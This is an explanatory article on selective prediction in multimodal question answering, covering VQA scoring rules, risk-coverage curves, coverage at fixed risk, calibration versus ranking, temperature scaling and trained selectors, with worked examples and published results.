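# Accuracy and reliability in multimodal question answering: why a high score does not show when a model should abstain

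## What does a leaderboard measure, and what does abstaining require?

Multimodal question answering is the task of answering a question about an image, a document or a video. Most systems that do this are now vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with reference answers, and publish the results on leaderboards. They usually rank models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly when it must answer every one.

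A model can also abstain by replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. Abstaining helps the user only if the model does it mainly on questions it would have answered incorrectly, and accuracy alone does not show whether it does.

Blind people were early users of visual question answering. From May 2011, the phone app VizWiz let them photograph an object, record a spoken question about it and get a reply from crowd workers or other helpers. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned 31,173 of these questions into a benchmark for automatic systems in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*. One user wanted the sell-by or use-by date on a carton of milk. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* that users with visual impairments often have no way to check a model's output themselves. If a model misreads the date, the user may well drink the milk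 or throw it out based on the wrong answer.

### Scoring the milk carton

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the open-ended form of the task together with a scoring rule that has lasted: *StaR-KVQA* (2025), a paper on questions that call for background knowledge, applies the same formula. Ten crowd workers answer each question in a brief phrase. A program then puts all the answers in lower case, turns number words into digits, strips punctuation and articles, and counts how many of the ten match the model's answer exactly. With m matches,

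credit = min(m / 3, 1).

The program does this ten times, leaving out a different annotator each time, and averages the results, a step that *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) writes out in full. Agrawal and colleagues added it so that machine scores would be comparable with human ones. Averaging changes the credit slightly. An answer that matches three annotators earns 1 in the seven rounds that include all three and 2/3 in the three rounds that leave one of them out, for an average of 0.9. One match earns 0.3, two earn 0.6, and four or more earn full credit.

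Suppose that six annotators read the carton as "march 12", three read it as "march 2", and one typed "unanswerable". The answer "march 12" scores 1, and "march 2" scores 0.9 even though it is ten days off. "April 30" and "I don't know" both score 0. The benchmark averages these scores over all its questions to get the accuracy by which it ranks models.

The rule can give full credit to contradictory answers. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field's datasets and methods, found that for more than 13% of the yes/no questions on photographs, "yes" and "no" each had enough support among the annotators to earn full credit. A program that answered "yes" to every yes/no question scored 71% on them. Exact matching also keeps the highest achievable score well below 100%, since "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. When Agrawal and colleagues scored people's answers against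 one another, people got 83.3% on the photographs.

This scoring rule discourages abstention because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess therefore never lowers a model's score and sometimes raises it. Unlike this rule, some later ones penalize errors.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system may answer or abstain on each question. It needs a model f that produces an answer f(x) for every input x (here an image and a question), a numerical confidence score c(x) for that answer, and a threshold θ. The system gives the answer when c(x) is at least θ and abstains otherwise. The function g(x) is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains.

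The confidence score may be the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, or it may come from a selector, a separate component trained to predict whether the answer is right. Neither method changes f, so the score can be used to withhold a wrong answer but not to correct it.

Two quantities describe how such a system performs on N questions:

coverage = (1/N) · Σ g(xᵢ)

risk = Σ g(xᵢ) · ℓᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ)

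Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Risk is the average error on those questions, where the error ℓᵢ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For benchmarks with partial credit, Whitehead and colleagues set ℓᵢ to one minus the credit, so "march 2" counts as a tenth of an error. This scoring makes strict risk targets harder to meet than they look. Human annotators who answered every photograph question would have a risk of nearly 17%, and a system can reach 1% only on questions where the annotators largely agree.

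As the threshold falls, coverage rises, and risk usually rises with it. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. At 100% coverage, the model never abstains, and risk is one minus accuracy. A leaderboard therefore reports only this point on the curve.

A user who can tolerate a certain error rate wants a different point. Coverage at risk, or C@r, is the largest coverage at which risk stays at or below r:

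C@r = max over θ of coverage(θ), subject to risk(θ) ≤ r.

C@1, for instance, is the largest share of questions a system can answer with no more than 1% of those answers wrong.

The table lists ten example answers from most to least confident. Answers 5, 9 and 10 are wrong. Each row shows what happens if the threshold is just below that answer's confidence.

| Place | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Risk |
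|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Accuracy is 70%. Coverage at zero risk is 40%, because the fifth answer is wrong and any threshold that admits the correct sixth, seventh and eighth answers also admits the fifth. At a tolerated risk of 15%, coverage is 80%, because the definition takes the largest coverage that meets the limit. Risk exceeds 15% at places 5 and 6, then falls below it at place 7 as the correct answers dilute the one error.

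One confident mistake therefore halved the number of questions this system could answer without error. Such mistakes matter more when the tolerated risk is lower. At a 1% limit, a system must give at least a hundred answers for one error to stay within the limit, so a few errors among its most confident answers can rule out many correct answers that it ranks lower.

C@r is also a best case, because Whitehead and colleagues use the correct answers to take the maximum over thresholds. This lets them compare confidence scores without the comparison also depending on how well someone picked each threshold. Anyone deploying a system has to set the threshold beforehand, on other questions.

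### Ranking and calibration

Every figure in the table depends on the order of the answers by confidence. If the scores are between 0 and 1, squaring them all leaves every figure the same, provided the threshold is squared too. Selective prediction requires confidence scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers above form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer ranks higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is about 0.86.

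Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, distinguish calibration from ranking with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but its identical scores can't be used to rank predictions, and every investment carries the same 5% chance of failure. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, since the true frequencies are 100% and 0%, but it ranks predictions perfectly, so an investor who ignores every prediction at 0.4 never loses. At a tolerated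 risk of 1%, Model A has a coverage of zero and Model B has a coverage of 40%.

Calibration does affect ranking in one case. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, note that a model that is miscalibrated on some inputs but not others will also rank its answers badly by confidence. If its confidence is too high on blurred photographs and about right on sharp ones, wrong answers about the blurred photographs rank above correct answers about the sharp ones.

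### Two reasons to abstain

The person holding the milk carton should hear "I don't know" if the date is legible but this particular model would misread it, or if a thumb covers the date and nobody could read it from the photograph. Kamath and colleagues make this distinction for questions about text. A question is unanswerable if the supplied evidence does not determine its answer, for any system or any person. Selective prediction also requires a model to abstain when its own answer would be wrong, even if another model or a human would get it right.

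If the date is covered, the model needs another photograph to answer. If the date is visible but the model cannot read it, another reader is needed instead, and a better model might not need to abstain.

Unanswerable questions are common when photographers cannot see what they have captured. Gurari and colleagues told annotators to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to use and "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten annotators chose one of these labels. These included a question about the type of pills in a photograph and one about an expiration date. Because the labels are among the reference answers, a model can earn ordinary credit on this benchmark by replying "unanswerable" where annotators did. Annotators could not similarly label the questions a given model is likely to get wrong, because those differ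 between models.

The two groups overlap in practice. Whitehead and colleagues found that some of the questions on which their models abstained were ambiguous or unanswerable. A low confidence score can identify cases from both groups, but the user can't tell from the score alone whether to take another picture or ask someone else.

### The reject option before vision-language models

Abstention is much older than visual question answering. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated reading worn or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine had one channel for each character and another for rejection. One of Chow's criteria for a good design was the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate, a trade-off now described in terms of risk and coverage. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*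 (1970) gave the general relation between the two rates.

Under Chow's rule, as Dietterich (2021) states it in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a model rejects a question when the probability of its best answer is below 1 − ε, where ε is the loss from a rejection and an error has a loss of 1. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting gives a lower loss once 1 − p exceeds ε. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are exactly known. A trained model only estimates them, and much of the later work deals with the difference between these estimates and the true probabilities.

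El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field the terms it now uses: selective classification, coverage and risk. They studied systems that must never err on the cases they accept, in a noise-free setting where some rule in a known set labels every case correctly. Their strategy keeps all the rules that fit the training data and rejects any case on which those rules disagree. With a finite set of rules, the share of rejected cases shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This guarantee does not hold in general for infinite sets. For linear classifiers, they construct a distribution of cases on which any system that guarantees zero errors has to reject everything. Achieving very low risk can therefore require low coverage even when the data contain no noise.

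Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the reject option, which lets a model abstain, to deep networks that were already trained. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the method sorts labelled examples by confidence and searches for a threshold above which the network should answer. At each candidate threshold, it uses the errors among the accepted examples to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed an error of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while covering almost 60% of the test images, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The confidence score was the network's highest output probability, which other researchers had criticised as a poor estimate of the chance of being right. Geifman and El-Yaniv replied that they needed the score only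 to rank examples. Their guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

Kamath and colleagues applied the approach to questions about text in 2020. In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues applied it to questions about images and found that models with high accuracy had low coverage at 1% risk. They also noted that an ordinary image and an ordinary question can be hard in combination, a difficulty that tasks with only one kind of input do not have.

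## Why can two equally accurate models differ in how far they can be trusted?

If two models each answer 90% of a benchmark correctly, their risk-coverage curves meet at 100% coverage, where both have a risk of 10%. At any lower coverage, risk depends on how each model's confidence scores rank its wrong answers relative to its correct ones. Accuracy limits how low the risk can be, but it does not determine that ranking.

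### The ceiling that accuracy sets

A model with accuracy a on N questions has aN correct answers to give, whatever the threshold. If it answers a share c of the questions, at most aN of its cN answers are correct, so its risk is at least 1 − a/c. A user who tolerates a risk of r needs 1 − a/c ≤ r, which rearranges to c ≤ a/(1 − r). Coverage cannot exceed 100% either, so

C@r ≤ min(1, a / (1 − r)).

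Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state the same limit in terms of selective accuracy, the share of answers given that are correct. If a model's accuracy on all questions is a, its selective accuracy can be 100% up to a coverage of a, and at most a/c at a higher coverage c. A system reaches this limit if it accepts every correct answer before any wrong one, which they call perfect ordering. At a tolerated risk of 1%, a model with 90% accuracy can cover at most 90.9% of the questions. To cover 95%, a model needs an accuracy of at least 94.05%.

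Partial credit can further lower the highest possible coverage. Whitehead and colleagues computed the best coverage that any confidence score could achieve for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate model they tested, with an accuracy of 70.01%. At 20% risk, this limit was 87.5%, which matches the formula. At 1% risk, it was 65.7%, compared with 70.7% from the formula, because part of the model's accuracy comes from partly credited answers, each of which adds some risk.

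Accuracy sets an upper limit on coverage at risk r (C@r), but it guarantees a minimum only when r is at or above the model's overall error rate, 1 − a. In that case the system can answer everything, and C@r is 100% however the confidence scores order the answers. If r is lower, C@r can be zero. Suppose the confidence scores rank every wrong answer above every correct one. Risk then starts at 100% and falls as correct answers are included, reaching its lowest value, 1 − a, at full coverage. That is still above r, so no threshold meets the limit. Even a model with 99% accuracy can therefore have zero coverage at 0.5% risk.

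### Nine confident errors or ten

The worst case does not require every error to be among the most confident answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and the user tolerates a risk of 1%. Nine of the 100 errors have the highest confidence and the other 91 have the lowest. In order of confidence, the first nine answers are wrong and the next 900 are correct, which brings the risk down to 9/909, or 0.99%. The next answer is wrong and raises the risk to 1.1%, so C@1 is 90.9%, the highest possible at 90% accuracy.

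If one more error moves to the top of the ranking, the lowest risk is 10/910, or 1.1%, after 910 answers. No threshold then meets the 1% limit, so C@1 is zero.

| Placement of the 100 errors | AUROC | Risk on the 500 most confident answers | C@1 | C@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the bottom | 1.00 | 0% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 9 at the top, 91 at the bottom | 0.91 | 1.8% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 10 at the top, 90 at the bottom | 0.90 | 2.0% | 0% | 100% |
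| All at the top | 0.00 | 20.0% | 0% | 100% |

All four systems have the same accuracy. The second and third differ by a single confident error, a wrong answer whose confidence score is as high as those of correct answers. In general, a risk limit r cannot be met once the number of errors at the top of the confidence ranking, k, exceeds aN · r/(1 − r), where aN is the number of correct answers. At a 1% limit, that is about one confident error per hundred correct answers. The other 90 errors do no harm here because a confidence threshold can remove them.

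The example also shows how fragile C@1 is. AUROC barely changes between the second and third rows, and a user who accepted a risk of 1.1% instead of 1% would get 91.0% coverage from the third system. Chance alone can produce a larger difference than one error, since the number of errors in a random test of 909 answers has a standard deviation of about three when the system's true risk is 1%.

C@1 can also hide a bad ordering. The first two systems have the same C@1, but the first makes no mistakes in its 900 most confident answers, while the second gets its nine most confident answers wrong. The second meets the 1% limit only if between 900 and 909 answers pass the threshold. Raising the threshold as a precaution until the system gave only 500 answers would nearly double the risk, to 1.8%.

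Trained models usually have errors scattered through the whole ranking, so their C@1 changes less abruptly, but it still varies more than accuracy. Whitehead and colleagues trained CLIP-ViL ten times from different random starting points. The standard deviation was 0.13 percentage points for accuracy and 0.71 points for C@1 with a trained selector, even though the average C@1 was much lower than the average accuracy.

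### How common measures rate a good ranker

Galil and colleagues give an extreme example of the difference between accuracy and ranking, using two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is 95% accurate but assigns the same confidence to every prediction, while Model B is 40% accurate but its confidence ranks predictions perfectly. At a tolerated risk of 1%, the highest coverage their accuracy allows is 96.0% for Model A and 40.4% for Model B. Model A achieves no coverage because its confidence does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones, whereas Model B achieves almost all of its maximum.

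Galil and colleagues calculated several common measures for the two models. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. Negative log-likelihood is a penalty that grows as the model gives the true outcome a lower probability, and the Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Lower is better for these four measures.

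| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% | A |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.4 | A |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| C@1 | 0% | 40% | B |

(The paper prints an AURC of 0.12 for Model B, but the area under its curve is about 0.23. Model A has the better value either way.)

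Only AUROC and coverage at a fixed risk show Model B's advantage, and only some users benefit from it. An investor who can accept a 5% error rate can act on all of Model A's predictions and should prefer Model A. Galil and colleagues add the case of a weather forecaster who must issue a forecast every day. Ranking does not help someone who cannot abstain, so calibration is the better measure for them.

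Ding and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that AUROC can rise when a model's least confident correct answer becomes wrong but keeps the same confidence score, because there is then one more error near the bottom of the ranking. In the ten-answer table of the previous section, the least confident correct answer is in eighth place. If it were wrong, accuracy would fall from 70% to 60% and coverage at 15% risk from 80% to 70%, but AUROC would rise from 0.86 to 0.92. Galil and colleagues reply that a real model's confidence would be unlikely to stay fixed while its answer changed, and that they found no general tendency for AUROC to favour inaccurate models. Their reply defends AUROC as a measure of ranking, but AUROC still can't replace coverage, since the altered model in this example answers fewer questions at the same risk.

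### Why the area under the curve depends on accuracy

Many papers summarise the whole risk-coverage curve by AURC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that it is an error rate in which some errors count more than others:

AURC = average of w(x) · ℓ(x), with w(x) = −ln(1 − G(x)).

Here ℓ(x) is the error, as before, and G(x) is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that of x. The weights average 1. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3 and one at the 99th percentile 4.6. A confident error gets more weight because it is among the given answers at almost every level of coverage.

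AURC depends on accuracy because a model with more errors has more terms to sum in the formula. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the weights average out and AURC equals the error rate, 1 − a. With perfect ordering, AURC is 1 − a + a ln a, the lowest possible value for that accuracy. A 40% accurate model with perfect ordering therefore has an AURC of 0.23, while a 95% accurate model that cannot rank its answers has an AURC of 0.05.

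Researchers often subtract the perfect-ordering value to correct for this. The result, excess AURC or E-AURC, is zero for any perfect ranker, so Model B gets the better value. But a score that ranks at chance level has an E-AURC of −a ln a, which still depends on the accuracy a. Galil and colleagues give the example of two models with constant confidence, one 20% accurate and the other 80%. Neither can rank its answers, yet their E-AURC values are about 0.32 and 0.18. Dividing E-AURC by its chance-level value removes this difference and gives 0 for perfect ordering and 1 for chance.

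These areas can also hide large differences in coverage at a strict risk limit. For the 1,000 questions above, AURC is 0.005 when all the errors are at the bottom of the confidence ranking, 0.055 when nine are at the top, and 0.060 when ten are. AURC separates the first two systems, which have the same C@1, but barely separates the last two, even though the system with nine errors at the top covers 90.9% of the questions at 1% risk and the system with ten covers none.

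Comparisons between papers are harder still. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction of earlier work on confidence signals for language models, compares AURC values only between signals for the same model on the same benchmark, because the values depend on the base error rate. It also could not establish which part of the curve the original study had averaged over. The original gave 0.068 as the AURC of a perfect ranking, but with 63.0% accuracy on its 300 problems, a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 if the average stopped at 73.7% coverage, as the description of the method implied.

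The measures in this section also don't account for how serious an error is, so misreading the sell-by date on a milk carton counts the same as misreading the brand name. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models when some errors are more serious than others, proves that two systems with errors at the same places in the ranking have the same AURC and E-AURC, however serious those errors are. It also constructs pairs in which the system with the better AURC is worse once the seriousness of errors is taken into account. The same reasoning applies to AUROC and C@r, which depend only on where the errors fall in the ranking.

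### What 523 image classifiers showed

A hypothetical model can combine any accuracy with any confidence ranking, but trained networks might not. Galil and colleagues examined this in 523 publicly available classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark in which networks sort photographs into 1,000 categories. These networks do not answer questions, but the set-up is otherwise the same as in selective prediction, with the highest output probability as the confidence score.

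The clearest comparison was between EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, and ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC. But its selective accuracy did not reach 95% at any coverage, so a user who tolerated only a 5% risk could not have used any of its answers. ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet-V2-XL also had the lowest AUROC of all 523 models, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.88.

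Over the whole set, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated. Their Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.03. Within single families of architectures, the correlation was often strong, but its sign differed:

| Family | Models | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9 | 1.00 |
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
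| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

The value for CLIP, which classifies a photograph by matching it to text labels, is uncertain because it rests on only nine models. The two XCiT rows are more informative because they compare the same architecture under different training. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another, changed the sign of the value and improved AUROC and calibration more than any other training method in the study. The more accurate models in a family may therefore rank predictions better or worse, depending on how they were trained.

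Galil and colleagues could not explain why some vision transformers did so well. The same architecture ranked much less well under other training recipes, and pretraining data, optimiser or image augmentation did not explain the difference. The successful recipes all used batches of 4,096 images and the others used smaller ones, but the researchers doubted that batch size alone was the reason.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, give the strongest reason to think accuracy matters more than these results suggest. They computed confidence scores in several ways from the outputs of 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, without retraining them. For 58 of the classifiers, a different score did considerably better than the highest output probability. The most successful replacement was the largest raw output divided by a measure of the outputs' overall size. When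 each classifier used its best score, the differences in ranking shrank, and the correlation between accuracy and AURC was nearly perfect. The scores now also predicted errors somewhat better for the more accurate classifiers.

On this evidence, many classifiers ranked their answers poorly because of the confidence score, and someone with access to the raw outputs could repair it. Cattelan and Silva's repair changed the order of the answers, which many recalibration methods cannot do. The near-perfect correlation is partly due to the choice of measure, since AURC depends on accuracy even when ranking is equal, although they report that accuracy became the main determinant at lower coverages too. But an average over the curve doesn't show what happens at 1% risk, where a handful of confident errors decides the result.

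### What recalibration can and cannot reorder

The simplest remedy for an overconfident model is to adjust its scores, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7, for example. Like the squaring in the previous section, any strictly increasing function φ keeps the answers in the same order, and exactly the answers that scored above a threshold θ now score above φ(θ). The risk-coverage curve, AUROC and C@r therefore stay the same, however much calibration improves.

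A function that is flat in places can lower C@r but never raise it. Histogram binning, for instance, gives all scores in an interval the same new value, so a threshold must accept all the answers in that interval or none of them. This removes possible thresholds and adds no new ones. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning in selective prediction for this reason.

Temperature scaling is less obvious. A classifier produces a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before that step. The most probable answer stays the same, and its probability becomes

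s = 1 / (1 + Σ exp((zⱼ − z*)/T)),

where z* is the largest logit and the sum runs over all the others. With two possible answers, the sum has one term, and the question with the larger lead over the rival has the higher confidence at every temperature. The order is then fixed. With three or more answers, it can change:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
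| (3, 2.5, −10) | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 0.79 | 0.45 |

In the first question, one alternative scores close to the leading answer and the other scores far below it. In the second, both alternatives score moderately below the leading answer. Raising the temperature makes these two moderate alternatives more probable, and together they eventually take more probability from the leading answer than the single close alternative does in the first question. Above a temperature of about 2.2, the leading answer is therefore less probable in the second question than in the first.

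Published work disagrees on whether temperature scaling changes confidence rankings. Whitehead and colleagues wrote that it does not and left it out of their experiments. They used vector scaling instead, which adjusts the logit of each possible answer separately. Their claim is correct when there are only two possible answers or when the score is based on the top logit alone, but not for their own models, whose confidence score was a softmax probability over a large set of possible answers. Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their classifiers on 5,000 images, tested it on the other 45,000, and found that AUROC improved for most. Networks with a fitted temperature below 1 tended to improve, while those with a temperature above 1 more often got worse.

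It is less clear how much reordering to expect. Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can reorder answers but consider the effect small. They argue that few pairs can swap because two questions have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That does not follow, because a pair swaps whenever its crossing point lies between 1 and the fitted temperature, as it does in the table for every temperature above 2.2. Their experiments support the claim better. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of three networks but left their E-AURC almost unchanged. Since Galil and colleagues saw larger gains on other networks, the benefit has to be measured for each model, and better calibration is not evidence of it.

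### Where the gap to perfect ordering comes from

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap at coverage c as the difference between the selective accuracy that perfect ordering would give and the one the system achieves. The area under this gap over all coverages is E-AURC. They prove that, with high probability, the measured gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

gap(c) ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + residual.

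| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | How often even the best possible predictor would be wrong on the accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation | How far the model is from that predictor on the accepted inputs | A larger or better trained model |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong share of the inputs | A score that reorders answers |
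| Sampling | Chance variation in a finite test, which shrinks with the square root of its size | More test questions |
| Residual | Imperfect optimisation, distribution shift, ties and badly set thresholds | Better engineering, training for the new data |

The sum is an upper bound, and the terms overlap. For example, a larger model usually has a smaller approximation term, and its probabilities may also rank its answers better. The terms therefore don't show what percentage each source contributes.

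The ranking term has a narrower meaning than AUROC. It compares the system with one that orders inputs by the true probability that the model is right, rather than by whether it turned out to be right. Suppose that each of Model A's stock predictions has a 95% chance of success, and nothing in the available data distinguishes the failures in advance. No score could improve on the constant one, so the ranking term is zero and the whole gap of five percentage points is noise. If the failures instead follow a pattern that a better score could capture, the ranking term is positive. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, even though they need different remedies.

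One way to tell such models apart is to train a second network to predict, from a model's internal features, which of its answers are wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain usable information that the confidence score leaves out. Rabanser and Papernot tried this with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the second network gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100 it gained a good deal over the ordinary output probability, with or without temperature scaling, and it gained more on photographs of 196 types of car. The second network could hardly improve on the combined confidence of five separately trained networks. Such an ensemble also reduced the gap the most in their direct comparison.

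They ran a smaller test of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on text-only multiple-choice questions. The 12-billion-parameter version had a lower E-AURC than the 4-billion one, and they conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. The last column here shows each value divided by −a ln a, the E-AURC of a chance-level ranking at accuracy a.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC relative to chance |
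|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 3 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model ranks its answers no better than the smaller one, relative to chance. Its gap is narrower because it makes fewer mistakes. On the 4-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling again improved calibration but did not change the gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

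## How many questions can accurate models answer when errors must be rare?

If a model with 90% accuracy ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence, it could answer 90.9% of questions at a risk of 1%, meaning that 1% of the answers it gave would be wrong. Measured coverage, the share of questions a model can answer at that risk, is far lower. In 2022, a model with 70% accuracy on a standard benchmark could answer about 7% of the questions, using its own probabilities as confidence scores. In 2026, Gemini-3-Pro was 90.1% accurate on a test with high-resolution images, but could answer 14.4% of the questions with the best of four confidence scores.

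### Four models from 2022

Whitehead and colleagues measured coverage for four models on VQA v2, a revision of the 2015 VQA benchmark. They kept 106,000 questions for the final test and trained the selectors on another 86,000, which the models had not seen in training. The table gives C@1 for three kinds of confidence score. The last column gives the coverage that perfect ordering would allow.

| Model | Accuracy | C@1, own probabilities | C@1, vector scaling | C@1, trained selector | Best possible C@1 |
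|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 60.3% |
| ViLBERT | 67.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 68.4% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 64.0% |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 15.7% | 65.7% |

CLIP-ViL could answer about 7,200 of the 106,000 questions at 1% risk when its own probabilities determined which questions to answer. The trained selector raised that to about 16,600, and a perfect ranking of its answers would have raised it to almost 70,000.

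ViLBERT was 2.5 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL, but its C@1 was 0.7 points higher when both used their own probabilities. That difference is small, and it compares a single trained ViLBERT with an average over ten trained copies of CLIP-ViL, so another copy of ViLBERT might not have scored higher. With the trained selector, CLIP-ViL's C@1 was 4.4 points higher than ViLBERT's. The comparison between Pythia and CLIP-ViL is more informative, because accuracy rose by 5.4 points from Pythia to CLIP-ViL while C@1 from the models' own probabilities rose by only one.

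The shortfall is much smaller when more errors are allowed. With the selector, CLIP-ViL covered 37.9% of the questions at 5% risk, 55.8% at 10% and 82.7% at 20%. The best possible coverage at 20% risk was 87.5%. CLIP-ViL's overall error was 30%, so the selector has to remove only some of the errors to meet a 20% limit. The selector also added less coverage at 20% risk (0.4 points) than at 1% (8.8 points).

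Partial credit keeps the best possible coverage below a/(1 − r), the ceiling set by accuracy, because a selector cannot withhold only the wrong part of a partly credited answer. At a 1% error limit, a system needs nine fully credited answers to offset one with 0.9 credit, and 69 to offset one with 0.3. About 78% of CLIP-ViL's answers earned some credit, but the published figures imply that no more than about 65% earned full credit.

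Wrong reference answers could also lower C@1, because a single correct answer marked as an error may use up the error allowance for a hundred others. Whitehead and colleagues therefore manually checked the answers marked wrong in their strictest setting. The vast majority were wrong, so faulty labels explain little of the gap.

### What the trained selector adds

The selector is a small neural network that runs after the main model has answered. Its inputs are four sets of numbers from inside that model, which represent the question, the image as processed in light of the question, the combination of the two, and the probabilities of the possible answers. The selector predicts how much credit the answer will earn, and this prediction is the confidence score.

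Whitehead and colleagues tested which inputs the selector needs, using CLIP-ViL and a separate set of 22,000 questions. C@1 was zero when the selector received only the image and 0.02% when it received only the question. It was 5.1% with only the answer probabilities, 13.3% with only the combined representation, and 12.9% with all four inputs. The selector therefore needs information about how the question and image fit together to identify errors at this limit, because the difficulty of either one alone is not enough.

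The selector's training target mattered as much as its inputs. When the selector was trained to classify answers as right or wrong, C@1 was 6.5%, about half of what it reached when trained to predict partial credit. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong target discards the difference between an answer three annotators gave and one all ten gave. At a 1% error limit, the selector has to rank the unanimous answers first.

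A trained selector can also correct for synonyms in a model's fixed list of answers. The model may divide its probability between two synonyms, leaving both with low probabilities even though its answer is almost certain to be right. The selector can learn that the two mean the same thing. In one published example, CLIP-ViL gave a correct answer that had a synonym. The model's probability was too low to pass the threshold, but the selector's score was high enough.

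The selector learned from 86,000 extra labelled questions, which could have given it an unfair advantage, so Whitehead and colleagues also used those questions to train the answering model further. The model's accuracy rose, but its coverage at low risk was still worse than when the questions were used to train a selector. In this case, at least, training a selector to rank answers was a better use of the extra data for a user with a strict limit on errors.

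### A selector that checks where the model looked

Whitehead and colleagues' selector needs access to the answering model's internals, which companies usually don't give to outsiders. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) describes a selector that uses only the model's outputs. The model is also asked to show the part of the image its answer is based on, which gives the selector more output to use.

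The answering model receives an image, a question and a zoom tool. It sends the coordinates of a region, and a program returns an enlarged crop. The model may then crop again or answer. The prompt includes an instruction to crop at least once. For the milk carton, a good record would contain a crop of the date stamp, a sentence or two of reasoning and the date.

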